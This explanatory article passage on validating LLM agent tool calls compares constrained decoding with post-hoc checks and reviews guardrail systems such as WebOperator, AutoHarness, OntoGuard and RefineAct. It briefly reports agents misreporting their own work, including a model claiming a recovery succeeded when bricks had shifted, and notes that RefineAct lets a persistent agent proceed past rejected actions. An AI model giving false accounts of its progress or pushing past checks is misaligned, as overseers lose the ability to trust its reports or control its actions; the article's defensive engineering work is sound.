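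The harness should finish every repair, rounding and currency conversion before the check, and pass on only the resulting object. If a staff member has to approve the refund, the approval screen should also take the amount from that object, because the model's summary may give a different figure. Making the object read-only prevents code from changing the amount after the check.

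## Should the format be enforced while the model writes or after it?

Anthropic's strict mode uses constrained decoding, or masking, which blocks invalid tokens as the model writes. A harness that uses it rarely has to reject a malformed call and pay for another. But masking may block what the model was about to write, and researchers disagree about whether this makes its answers worse.

### One token at a time

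At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks a token. Suppose the reply so far is `{"tool": "refund", "order_id": 1042, "amount": ` and the schema requires a number next. Suppose also that the model assigns 60% to `80`, 25% to `50`, and 15% to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "80 dollars". The software sets the quotation mark's probability to zero because no valid reply continues with one. It then divides the other two probabilities by their total, 0.85, so that they add up to one again. The probability of `80` rises to about 71% and that of `50` to about 29%.

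Let Z_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, which is 0.85 here. Without a mask, the probability of a complete reply Y, written P(Y), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each of them by Z_t, so a reply of T tokens ends up with probability

```
P_C(Y) = P(Y) · 1[Y valid] / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)
```

where 1[Y valid] equals 1 for a valid reply and 0 for any other.

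The harness can instead let the model write freely, reject invalid replies and sample again until one is valid. As in the earlier example of 1,000 refund conversations, this keeps the valid replies in their original proportions, because it divides all their probabilities by the same number, the chance that a free reply is valid. Masking can change the proportions, because it divides each reply's probability by a number that depends on the tokens in that reply.

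### A two-token example

Suppose a reply has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, only one second token is valid, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01. After B, only one second token is valid, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9.

```
                          answer A               answer B
one free draw             0.9 × 0.01   = 0.009   0.1 × 0.9    = 0.09
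masking                   0.009 / 0.01 = 0.90    0.09 / 0.9   = 0.10
rejecting and redrawing   0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 0.09   0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91
```

Masking returns the A answer 90% of the time, and redrawing returns the B answer about 91% of the time. The mask allows both A and B at the start because each can still lead to a valid reply, however unlikely. When the software reaches the step with probability 0.01, it has already committed to A. Redrawing avoids this but accepts only 9.9% of draws, so it needs about ten replies on average to get a valid one.

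Whether masking or validating afterwards works better depends on why the model's preferred continuation is invalid. If the model would have written "80 dollars" where the schema requires 80, only the notation is wrong, and masking keeps the amount. Masking does worse when the rules exclude the amount itself. Suppose a grammar allows only whole-dollar refunds up to $50, and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. If the model starts to write 80, the mask allows the 8, because $8 is a permitted refund, but then blocks the 0, and the customer gets $8. A validator would have rejected the $80 refund, and the model might well have written $50 when sampled again.

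### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, a preprint from October, prove that masking cannot lower a model's accuracy under certain conditions. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and consider a single correct answer, Y*. They assume that Y* satisfies the constraint and that the mask always leaves at least one token the model could choose. No Z_t can exceed 1, so the product of the Z's cannot either, and dividing by it gives

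```
P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 · … · Z_T)  ≥  P(Y*)
```

Accuracy rises if, at any step toward Y*, the mask removes a token that the model might have chosen. Otherwise it stays the same. A similar result holds when the software always takes the most probable token, as it did in most of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. If the reply written without the mask is valid, the mask blocks none of its tokens, so the masked reply is identical.

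The proof compares masking with one free draw, counting an invalid answer as wrong, and does not cover redrawing. In the two-token example, if B is correct, a free draw scores 0.09, masking 0.10 and redrawing 0.91. If A is correct, the scores are 0.009, 0.90 and 0.09. Masking beats a single free draw in both cases, as the proof requires, but scores far below redrawing when B is correct.

The experiments used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten worked on the tasks, and in one set-up the eleventh extracted the answers from their free text. The tasks were GSM8K, competition problems from AIME 2026, and joining the last letters of four or eight names. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish format constraints, which enforce only the JSON, from validity constraints, which also restrict the answer, for instance to exactly four letters.

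The reported gain of "up to 17.4%" from validity constraints is a rise of 17.4 percentage points for Llama 3 8B on the four-name task, from 53.6% to 71.0%. The format constraint alone left this model at 53.6%, so the whole gain came from restricting the answer to four letters. In one reply to this task, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". With the mask, the answer was "aady". A developer can get this kind of gain only by knowing something about the answer in advance, in this case its length.

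Format constraints helped a lot when a model's unconstrained replies did not parse. When Qwen3.5-9B was asked to put both its reasoning and its answer into JSON, constraints raised its score on the four-name task from 23.1% to 86.7%. Some gains like this would have been possible without a mask, because Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON inside a code fence as a failure. They argue that a developer who accepts fences should write a grammar that allows them, since otherwise the mask rules out correct answers and the proof no longer applies.

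Where the mask starts also matters. Llama 3 8B solved 2.0% of the four-name problems when it had to write JSON from its first token, with a field for its reasoning, and 71.0% when it could reason freely and the mask applied only to a short JSON answer at the end. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the format the prompt asks for, not to the mask. But some unmasked models, asked for JSON alone, reasoned in plain text first and added the JSON at the end. The scoring counted those replies as failures, so any harm from the mask preventing that reasoning would not show in the scores.

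### Experiments that find a loss

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Z_t). In the two-token example, the distortion is 4.6 for the ending after A and 0.1 for the ending after B. Requiring JSON can cause such distortion from the first character, because a model that would otherwise begin with "The answer is" gives an opening brace very little probability.

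They tested six models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Every prompt in the table below asked for JSON. The first column of scores counts all correct answers, and the other two count only those in valid JSON.

| Model | Correct, no mask | Correct and valid, no mask | Correct and valid, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
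| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Masking lowers accuracy by 9 to 28 points if any correct answer counts, but makes almost no difference if only valid replies count. The two unmasked columns come from separate experiments, whose prompts may have differed slightly, but the pattern is the same for all six models. Without a mask, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 71% of the problems and gave about 40% of the answers in usable form. With the mask, nearly every reply was usable, but only 44% were correct. These results fit the proof, which concerns only valid replies. A harness that could read correct but badly formatted answers would therefore do much better without the mask.

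Reddy and colleagues' proposed remedy, draft-conditioned decoding, uses two passes. The model first writes a draft with no restrictions. The software then adds the draft to the prompt, and the model generates the JSON with a mask. Because the draft already contains an answer, the model gives the JSON tokens a higher probability. For the 1B model on MATH500, the average share of probability on allowed tokens rose from 0.46 to 0.82. On GSM8K, the share of its replies that were both correct and valid rose from 15.24% to 39.0%, and a 7B model's share rose from 81.6% to 91.3%.

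Some of that gain may come from letting the model write more. With the total number of tokens held equal, drafting still raised the 1B model's MATH500 score from 6.4% to 15.8%, but the 1.5B model gained only 3.4 points. Averaged over the models on GSM8K, taking the most common answer from 13 masked replies scored 73%, while a single draft followed by a masked reply scored 78%.

The second pass can also turn a correct draft into a wrong or invalid final reply. Across four models, this happened to between 16% and 27% of correct drafts. A shop that used this method would have to validate the refund in the final JSON rather than the one in the draft.

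Ray found a similar pattern when he tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on simple puzzles. With a mask, valid replies rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Answers that were both correct and usable fell by only one point, from 12.0% to 11.0%, while valid but wrong replies rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. That increase matters more for an agent than for a puzzle, because the parser stops an invalid refund call but may let through a valid one with the wrong amount.

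In Ray's calendar test, every reply matched the schema with or without the mask, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with the mask. Of the 104 wrong calls in the masked run, 102 had only the duration wrong. Masking alone cannot explain this result. A mask that permits every valid reply never makes a valid reply less probable, and the probabilities must add up to one, so if all unmasked replies are already valid, the mask changes nothing.

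The two runs must have differed in some other way. The masked run may have had a different prompt, or its grammar may have been narrower than the schema, for example by fixing the order of the fields or the spaces between them. Ray does not identify the cause. The prompt template he prints is probably not the full prompt, because it doesn't name the fields that the schema requires, yet all 200 unmasked replies used them correctly.

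### How much the prompt explains

A prompt that asks for JSON can lower accuracy even without a mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately. Models were correct 61.5% of the time when they could answer in any form, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a particular format, and 55.7% when a mask was added. The prompt accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost, or about 70%. The mask was worth the other 1.6 points because it raised the share of replies in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

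Reddy and colleagues made the same comparison on MATH500 and found nearly the opposite. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, while the mask lowered it by the 9 to 28 points described above. A difference in scoring doesn't explain the disagreement. The 57.3% accuracy in *The Format Tax* is higher than the 55.7% of replies that were in the right format, so that experiment must also have given credit for badly formatted answers.

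The schemas may explain part of the difference. On MATH500, Reddy and colleagues required a list of solution steps followed by the answer, all in JSON from the first token. Without a mask, a model could ignore this format and reason as usual, but the mask prevented that. Qwen 2.5 7B seems to have ignored the format often, since the prompt alone lowered its score by only 0.2 points but many of its replies were unusable. *The Format Tax* averages over several tasks and four formats, some of which may have interfered less with the reasoning.

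Different prompts and scoring rules explain most of the conflict between the October proof and the experiments that find losses, but not the conflict between these two. In practice, the studies all support letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to the final call. The losses then shrink or disappear, and Ray gives the same advice. None of these experiments tested large commercial models on customer-service decisions, and setting a refund amount may need less reasoning than solving a competition problem.

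### When the grammar excludes correct answers

The proof applies only when the constraint permits the correct answer. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when it doesn't, using an existing tool that checks each new token of a TypeScript program against the language's grammar and type rules. TypeScript lets a function call another one that appears later in the file, but the tool does not support this. The tool would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without a mask.

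In one task, a model was about to call `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined further down. The tool blocked the name after `is`, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong results. In other runs, the same substitution made the model loop until it reached the time or token limit. As in the $8 refund, the mask blocked the model's continuation after it had already written the start of a word.

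Across six models, programs written without the mask passed their tests more often in almost every setting. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 82.3% without the mask and 72.3% with it. Training the model to write programs that the tool accepts raised its score with the mask to 77.6%.

Biagiola and colleagues then tested TOML, a simple configuration file format for which they could write a complete grammar. The table shows how often the output matched the reference file exactly.

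| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | No space allowed before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

A complete grammar helped the smallest model a lot but didn't help the largest. Forbidding a space that doesn't affect the file's meaning ruined the largest model's output, mostly by making it run out of time, while banning comments did no harm. A grammar's author would have trouble predicting these effects, so before using the grammar as a mask, the shop should run its unmasked replies through it to find any correct ones that the mask would make impossible.

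The wording of an answer can matter in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then masked both words so the models could answer only with alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. A shop that renames its refund tool in the grammar but not in the prompt could see a similar drop in accuracy.

### What masking costs in time

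Measured slowdowns from masking range from almost none to more than tenfold. In Ray's calendar test, a call took 1.63 seconds without the mask and 1.69 seconds with it. Reddy and colleagues ran all 500 MATH500 problems in batches on one Nvidia H100 processor. Masked generation took 2.4 times as long as free generation for a 1.5B model and 10.6 times as long for a 7B model. Galeone and colleagues report slowdowns of 3.6 to 8.2 times.

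These figures don't all measure the same thing. The software has to compute a mask of allowed tokens for each request at every step, and the slowdown depends on how quickly it does this and how many requests it handles together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model takes 10 milliseconds per token for a whole batch and each mask takes 0.2 milliseconds. A single request slows down by 2%. With 200 requests in the batch and masks computed one after another, each step takes 50 milliseconds, five times as long as without masks. An optimised grammar engine avoids much of this delay by computing most of the masks in advance and the rest while the model processes the next token.

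Reply length also affects the totals. In the timing test by Reddy and colleagues, the unmasked models produced no valid JSON, so their replies may have been shorter than the masked ones. The ratio of 10.6 is large partly because the baseline was fast. The 7B model finished all 500 problems in about 9 seconds without the mask and 94 seconds with it, a difference of 0.17 seconds per problem. Writing a draft first added another 13% to 46% to the masked time, depending on the model.

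Complicated rules add more delay. With the TypeScript tool, Gemma 2 2B reached the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens in about 6% of its HumanEval runs, compared with 0.1% without it. A refund call has three short fields, so a mask that starts only after the model's reasoning would apply to a few dozen tokens. A shop that runs its own model should time the mask under its usual load, because testing one request at a time can miss most of the delay.

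### Rules that depend on the state

A mask can enforce the $50 limit on order 1042 only if the harness rebuilds the grammar from the database before every reply. Since the allowed tokens can depend on what the model has already written, one grammar can cover all of a customer's orders:

```
order_id 1042   amount from 0.01 to 50.00
order_id 1077   amount from 0.01 to 12.50
order_id 1090   no refund, delivered 41 days ago
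```

A mask built from this grammar can turn a forbidden refund into a permitted refund on the wrong order. If the customer asks about order 1090 and the model has already chosen the refund tool, the mask blocks that order number. The model then has to write 1042 or 1077, and the call satisfies every rule in the shop's policy. A validator would have rejected the refund on order 1090 and could have returned the reason to the model. The mask could also cause a wrong refund if the amount came before the order number, because a model that wrote $50 for order 1077 would then have to write 1042. The grammar should at least let the model cancel the refund after choosing the tool, for example by writing `null` as the order number.

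Some rules change while the model is writing. TOML forbids defining the same key twice, and enforcing this would require a grammar that forbids each key once the model has used it. The complete grammar of Biagiola and colleagues does not do this. Conflicting keys accounted for 66 of the 102 faulty files they counted for Qwen 2.5 32B. Limiting the total of several refunds in one reply would similarly require the grammar to keep a running total.

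A grammar rebuilt before each turn suits chess better than refunds, because the position cannot change while the model writes its move. The harness can list the legal moves, and a mask that permits only those would prevent both the unparseable replies and the illegal moves in *LLM CHESS*. A refund limit can change while the model writes, so the payment code still has to compare the amount with the database before it pays.

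## How does a validator know which actions are legal?

Neither a mask nor a later check can enforce a rule until someone has put it in a form that code can test. The usual form is a list of preconditions, the facts that must hold before an action may run. An action a belongs to the legal action set A(s) when every one of its preconditions holds in the current state s:

```
a ∈ A(s)   when   p(s) is true for every precondition p of a
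```

A single false precondition makes the action illegal. The validator therefore needs a complete list of preconditions and up-to-date facts to test them against.

### Preconditions for order 1042

For order 1042, with $50 still refundable 12 days after delivery, the shop's rules give these results:

| Proposal | Precondition | Order 1042 | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 | At most 30 days since delivery | 12 days | Yes |
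| Refund $80 | Amount above $0 | $80 | Yes |
| Refund $80 | Amount within payment less earlier refunds | $80 against $50 | No |
| Refund $50 | Amount within payment less earlier refunds | $50 against $50 | Yes |
| Cancel | Not yet shipped | Delivered | No |

The validator rejects $80 because of one failed precondition, and it can name that precondition in its message (amounts in cents):

```
BLOCK("amount 8000 exceeds refundable balance 5000")
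```

The validator should test every precondition, even after one fails. On day 41, an $80 refund would break both the time limit and the balance limit. A model that receives only the balance error will probably propose $50 next, which would still break the time limit.

The shop's staff take for granted that an order must belong to the customer who is asking, but the written policy omits this precondition. A validator built only from the written policy would let one customer cancel another's unshipped order.

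### Listing every action or testing one

White can open a chess game with 20 moves, and some game software prints the full list for the player. A chess program gets such a list by generating every move the pieces could make and discarding those that leave the player's own king in check. A harness can then put the list in the prompt, build a mask from it or check whether the model's move is on it.

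A validator doesn't need a list of legal refund amounts, and it can't have a list of every legal email. Checking a proposed action can also be far easier than finding a legal one. Code can quickly check whether eight people are free at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, but it may have to search weeks of calendars to find a time when all eight are free. If the harness doesn't run that search, the model has to keep proposing times by guesswork.

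Researchers in AI planning have described actions by their preconditions since the 1970s. Their languages also list each action's effects, because a planner has to predict the state several steps ahead. A validator often doesn't need the effects, since it can read the new state after the action runs.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, has two similar techniques. Invalid-action masking blocks whole actions, just as constrained decoding blocks tokens. It suits games with a fixed list of moves better than tools that accept free text. Shielding uses a separate program, the shield, built from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. The shield blocks an action if it could lead to a state from which breaking the rule is unavoidable, even if the action does no immediate harm. A list of preconditions covers such cases only if someone has worked out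 the dangerous states in advance.

### Reading the facts from their source

The validator should read payments and earlier refunds from the shop's payment records, the delivery date from the courier's data and the customer's identity from the login. The same details in the conversation may be outdated or wrong. Suppose the refund tool had a field called `already_refunded`, and the model entered 0 because the customer wrote that the first refund never arrived. A validator that relied on this field would calculate a limit of $80 and approve the refund.

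Recent models also lose track of changes that they could have observed. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents build LEGO structures in a simulator, where a badly fitted brick can slip. In one run, two joined bricks drifted by about 21 mm, but GPT-6 treated this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. In another, the supporting bricks had moved by 66 to 73 mm, but Claude Opus 5 said its recovery had succeeded and kept planning to build at the old location. These are individual cases, and in other runs both models noticed and corrected a displaced brick. A validator could have caught both errors if it took the bricks' positions from the simulator, but not if it relied on the model's account.

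The limit can change at any time, so the harness also has to read the state again before every action. For refunds, this takes one database query per proposal.

### Two refunds of $40

Even a fresh check can be out of date by the time the money moves. Suppose the customer has one chat open in the shop's app and another on its website, and both agents propose a $40 refund:

```
step   chat in the app        chat on the website     refundable after step
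1      reads balance, $50                              $50
2                             reads balance, $50       $50
3      40 ≤ 50, accepts                                $50
4                             40 ≤ 50, accepts         $50
5      pays $40                                        $10
6                             pays $40                 −$30
```

Each validator applied the right rule to a figure that was correct when the validator read it. Counting the earlier $30, the customer has now received $110 for an $80 order. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Checking just before the payment makes the error rarer but always leaves some time between the check and the payment.

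The shop can close the gap by making the check and the change a single transaction, a group of database operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. For this rule, one conditional update is enough:

```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = refunded + 4000
WHERE  id = 1042
AND    refunded + 4000 <= paid
AND    delivered_on >= CURRENT_DATE - 30
```

The first request raises the total refunded from $30 to $70. The database makes the second request wait until the first has finished, then tests the conditions against the new total. Another $40 would bring it to $110, which exceeds the $80 paid, so the update changes nothing and the harness treats the proposal as rejected. Putting a separate read and write inside an ordinary transaction may not be enough, because many databases by default let two transactions read the same total before either one changes it. The read therefore needs a lock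 or a stricter setting.

A database transaction cannot include a payment by an outside company. The shop can first reserve the $40 in its own records, then request the payment, and release the reservation if the payment fails. If no answer arrives, the shop doesn't know whether the money has moved, and repeating the request could pay the customer twice. The balance check can miss this, because two refunds of $20 would both fit within the $50 limit. The shop should send the same reference number with both requests so the payment company can ignore the repeat.

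### What the validator cannot see

Some preconditions depend on facts that aren't currently visible. In chess, for example, a king that has already moved can't castle, but a diagram of the board doesn't show whether it has moved. The harness therefore has to keep a record of the game as well as the current position.

Agents that use websites have this problem at almost every step, because a site keeps its data on a server and sends the browser only a page. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) checks each proposed action against the live page. It rejects clicks on buttons that are missing, hidden or disabled, and attempts to type into read-only fields. It also tests whether a web address exists before the agent goes there. Separately, it adjusts which types of action are on offer, so the agent cannot choose "go back" on the first page.

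Dihan and colleagues added these measures one at a time to an agent running GPT-4o and gave it 155 web tasks. The agent solved 74 tasks without either measure, 76 with the adjusted list of actions, and 83 when code also checked each proposal. It generated fewer actions per task, 8.67 instead of 9.30. On map tasks, however, the number solved fell from 14 of 26 to 11.

A page check confirms that the browser can click a button, but not that the shop permits the result. For example, a refund button may stay active on the page after a colleague has refunded the order in another window. The shop's server therefore has to check again whether the refund is allowed.

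WebOperator also explores several routes through a site, so it sometimes returns to an earlier page and repeats actions there. Before each repeated action, it compares the page in a separate browser tab with a snapshot from the first visit, and it abandons the attempt if they differ. After an action that changes data on the server, it treats all earlier pages as invalid. It tries to predict which actions will change data, mainly from the element's type and label. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged changed lasting data, judging mostly by the requests the browser then sent.

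A fact can also be missing. If the courier has sent no delivery date, the 30-day rule can't be evaluated, and the result of the check may depend on the programming language. JavaScript treats the empty value `null` as zero in this kind of comparison, so `null <= 30` is true and the refund passes. The validator should count an unknown precondition as unmet until the harness has found the missing fact or passed the case to staff.

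### Rules about the order of steps

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, validate the account, approve the transaction and then execute the transfer. A transfer request that looks valid on its own is still illegal if the transaction hasn't been approved.

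The validator that American Express describes checks whether the required steps are complete, whether the action fits the current point in the workflow, and whether the agent has reached its repetition limit. If the agent requests the transfer too early, the validator returns a structured error naming the missing step. The repetition limit would stop an agent that looks up order 1042 forty times in a row. The article describes a design and reports no measurements of how well it works.

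Preconditions can express such rules if the state s includes a log of completed steps. The harness should write that log itself, when a tool reports success, and each entry has to identify what the step applied to:

```
validate(t)   requires   identity_verified(customer of t)
approve(t)    requires   validated(t)
transfer(t)   requires   approved(t)
```

Here t stands for one transaction, with its amount and recipient. If the log recorded only that an approval was given, approval for a $50 transfer would also allow one for $5,000. Some entries also have to expire, so if the customer changes the receiving account after the validation step, the agent has to validate it again.

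### Validators that a model writes

A developer who writes preconditions by hand has to repeat the work for every new tool or game. In AutoHarness, Lou and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the code that would later check its own moves. For each game, the model writes two Python functions:

```
propose_action(board)             returns a move
is_legal_action(board, action)    returns True or False
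```

The method improves these functions by trial and error:

1. The software runs the current code in ten parallel copies of the game, for at most 1,000 steps. It stops when the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. It collects up to five failed steps, together with their error messages.
3. Flash reads the failures and writes a new version. If `is_legal_action` accepted an illegal move, Flash revises both functions. If `is_legal_action` correctly rejected the move, Flash revises only `propose_action`.
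4. The search ends when every move is legal or the time runs out.

A new version can be worse than the one it came from, so the software keeps all versions in a tree and has to choose which to revise next. It uses Thompson sampling, which in its basic form draws a random success rate for each version from the range that its record makes plausible, then picks the version with the highest draw. Suppose one version made 90 legal moves out of 100 and another made two out of three. The draw for the first will nearly always be close to 0.9, while the draw for the second could easily be anything from 0.2 to 0.9, so the software picks the second about 6% of the time. Most revisions go to the best code so far, but the software occasionally revises a version with a short record.

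The search took 14.5 iterations on average across the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used for full matches. It took fewer than ten for nineteen games and 64 for chess. Lou and colleagues then tested the finished code on new rollouts of 1,000 steps, with ten random seeds per game, and all its moves were legal in all 145 games. They had removed the lists of legal moves that some games print, to make the test harder. A developer should keep such a list, because it comes from the game itself.

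In full matches, Flash proposed moves and `is_legal_action` checked them. If the function rejected a move, Flash received a warning and tried again. Across 16 two-player games, with 40 matches each, Flash with its validator won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Flash with the validator also won 64.8% of matches against Flash without one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no validator either, so some of its losses may have come from illegal moves. Lou and colleagues did not report matches in which both models had validators, which would have shown which model plays better.

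The same search can produce code that plays without a model. Lou and colleagues scored this code zero if it made an illegal move and otherwise between 0.5 and 1, depending on its result in the game. The search took 89.4 iterations on average. In 16 single-player games, the code earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.745 for Flash with a validator and 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

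### What the perfect test score leaves open

The abstract of *AutoHarness* claims that the code prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games, but the appendix shows that in actual play, Flash with its validator made illegal moves in seven of the 16 single-player games. The table gives the share of legal moves in five of those seven games and in Minesweeper, where every move was legal.

| Game | Flash alone | Flash with validator |
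|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 67.97% | 98.25% |
| Rush Hour | 82.17% | 97.24% |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.70% | 96.59% |
| Sokoban | 91.89% | 98.48% |
| Lights Out | 100% | 99.76% |
| Minesweeper | 88.69% | 100% |

A likely reason is that `propose_action` generated the moves in the test rollouts, while Flash generated them in actual play. A function that correctly classifies the cautious moves from `propose_action` may never have been tested on the stranger moves that a language model proposes.

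The test does not prove that the code is correct, even for the kinds of moves that the rollouts contained. Zero errors in 10,000 steps is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.03% (the usual 95% bound), and rare rules may not come up at all. In the chess example that Lou and colleagues print, the player receives a diagram of the board and no record of earlier moves. The chess code scored 100%, but if `is_legal_action` receives only that diagram, it cannot judge every castling move correctly, because castling is illegal if the king or rook has already moved.

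The search also had no way to correct false rejections. Flash revised `is_legal_action` when the function accepted an illegal move, but not when it refused a legal one. A function that permitted only one legal move in each position would get a perfect score. Lou and colleagues do not report how often their validators refused legal moves, although the match results suggest that Flash still had enough good moves to choose from.

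AutoHarness also needs an environment that reveals illegal actions. A game engine returns an error immediately, but the shop's payment system might pay an illegal $80 refund, and the search would then count it as legal. To build a test system that rejects such refunds, the shop would have to program the refund rule, which would already give it a validator. The method is more useful where an existing system rejects illegal requests but each rejection is slow or costly, as when a bank refuses a badly prepared transfer a day later.

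### Rules learned from demonstrations

A developer may have records of correct behaviour even when nothing reports errors. *OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from expert runs in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. A language model first rewrites the logs in a uniform format. Code then looks at the five actions before each target action and treats any action that appears there often enough as a prerequisite. For physical rules, it compares the state before and after each action. To cover objects without rules, a language model adds facts from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge.

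At run time, the check compares a proposed action with the agent's history and the current state, which a language model extracts from the game's text. In a plant-breeding task, it blocks the agent from picking up a seed that does not exist yet or opening the beehive before the plants have flowered.

An action that often comes before another is not always necessary for it. Liu and colleagues divide the number of times an action appears in the five-step windows by the total number of actions in them. An action that appears exactly once before every target therefore scores 1/5, the same as one that fills the whole window in a fifth of cases and never appears in the rest. The method could also turn a habit into a precondition, such as a photograph that the shop's staff nearly always asked for before a refund. The validator would then refuse a refund for an item missing from the parcel, which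 nobody can photograph.

Liu and colleagues measured such false rejections by testing the check on 200 valid actions from expert runs and 200 invalid ones from another agent's failures. It rejected 31 of the valid actions (15.5%) and, given its reported precision of 98.5%, accepted about three invalid ones. GPT-4, judging the same actions without the rules, rejected only 12 valid actions but accepted about 58 invalid ones. The true rate of false rejections may be higher, because the rules and the valid test actions came from the same kind of expert runs. An agent with a different but correct method would depart from those runs more often.

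When Liu and colleagues removed the rules about the order of steps, the effect depended on the task. The score on a long genetics task fell from 96.3 to 82.0 out of 100, while the score on a short task about finding the longest-lived animal rose from 91.6 to 98.5. These scores are the best of three runs, so they may overstate how well all versions perform.

In another test on four tasks, Liu and colleagues varied the number of expert runs. With only ConceptNet and no expert runs, 91% of the agent's action sequences ran without an error, compared with 92% with all the expert runs. But only 57% completed the task, compared with 86% with all the expert runs. The expert runs apparently helped the agent more by supplying a plan than by preventing impossible actions.

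OntoGuard enforces a learned rule even if the rule is wrong. The model receives an explanation and can propose another action, but the run fails after a fixed number of rejections. In the shop example, the customer with the missing item would get no refund from the agent. If neither the expert runs nor ConceptNet supplies a necessary rule, the action it would have forbidden goes through.

### Rules derived from the user's instruction

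*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives a new set of rules from each request. GPT-4o-mini translates the user's instruction into a goal in Prolog, a logic programming language. OpenAI's o1 then breaks the goal into steps and gives each one a precondition and a result. At run time, a Prolog program tests the agent's actions against these steps.

In their example, a user asks the agent to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance exceeds $1,000. In simplified form, the derived rules are:

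```
check_balance     requires  nothing          result  balance known
transfer_money    requires  balance known    result  transfer complete
```

If the agent tries to transfer the money first, the check blocks it and points to `check_balance`. But the preconditions omit the user's condition, so with a balance of $600, the transfer would pass once the agent had checked the balance. The derived plan also requires the user's confirmation, which might catch the mistake. Batole and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a check based on a faulty translation enforces that translation instead of the user's goal.

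RefineAct also keeps its own list of established facts instead of tracking the full state of the outside system. Once the agent has checked the balance, "balance known" stays on the list even if another payment has since reduced the balance. RefineAct can therefore enforce the order of steps but not a limit on an amount.

On 144 simulated tasks, such as managing files and making bank transfers, RefineAct was associated with a drop in the share of tasks with a safety failure from 77% to 39%. The average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. GPT-4o did the scoring. The improvement may not come from the check alone, because the check's error messages point the agent to the next step of a plan that o1 wrote, and the baseline agent had no such plan. Batole and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether GPT-4o-mini or o1 ran the checked agent.

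Unlike OntoGuard, RefineAct lets the agent go ahead with its latest proposal after three failed attempts to revise an action, unless that proposal is to declare the task finished. A false rule therefore delays legitimate work without stopping it, but a correct rule also delays a persistent agent by only three attempts. The check triggered 292 revision requests, and after 94 of them the agent did not find an acceptable action within its three attempts. Most of the 94 were premature attempts to finish, which cannot go ahead this way, so fewer than 94 blocked actions ran anyway.

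A separate list names commands that RefineAct should never run, such as `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a computer. The description of the retry loop doesn't distinguish them from other rejected actions. The check looks for the listed text anywhere in the command, so it would also reject `rm -rf /tmp/old-build`, which deletes one temporary folder.

A shop can find many faulty rules before they affect customers by running a derived validator over past refunds. If staff approved 2,000 refunds last month and the validator rejected 310 of them, someone could review those 310 and would find the refunds for missing items among them. Past refunds will contain few illegal requests, so the shop also has to write its own test cases, such as a refund of $50.01 on order 1042, a refund on day 31 and a request to cancel a stranger's order.

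## What should happen after an action is rejected?

Blocking the $80 refund on order 1042 leaves the customer's request unanswered, so the harness needs a rule for what to do next. The right response depends mostly on why the validator rejected the action.

| Response | Works when | Order 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample again from the same prompt | The fault was a slip, such as a missing brace | The next reply may propose $50 |
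| Return an error message | The model lacked a fact or misread a rule | "At most $50 is refundable" |
| Offer a list of legal actions | The list is short | Look up, escalate, or refund up to $50 |
| Run a safe default | Some action is harmless in this state | Look up the order again |
| Do nothing | Waiting costs little | Leave the request open |
| Hand over to a person | No legal action meets the need, or the rule may be wrong | Staff decide on an exception |

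Sampling again helps only if the next reply can differ. If the temperature, which controls randomness, is zero, the model will usually repeat the rejected call.

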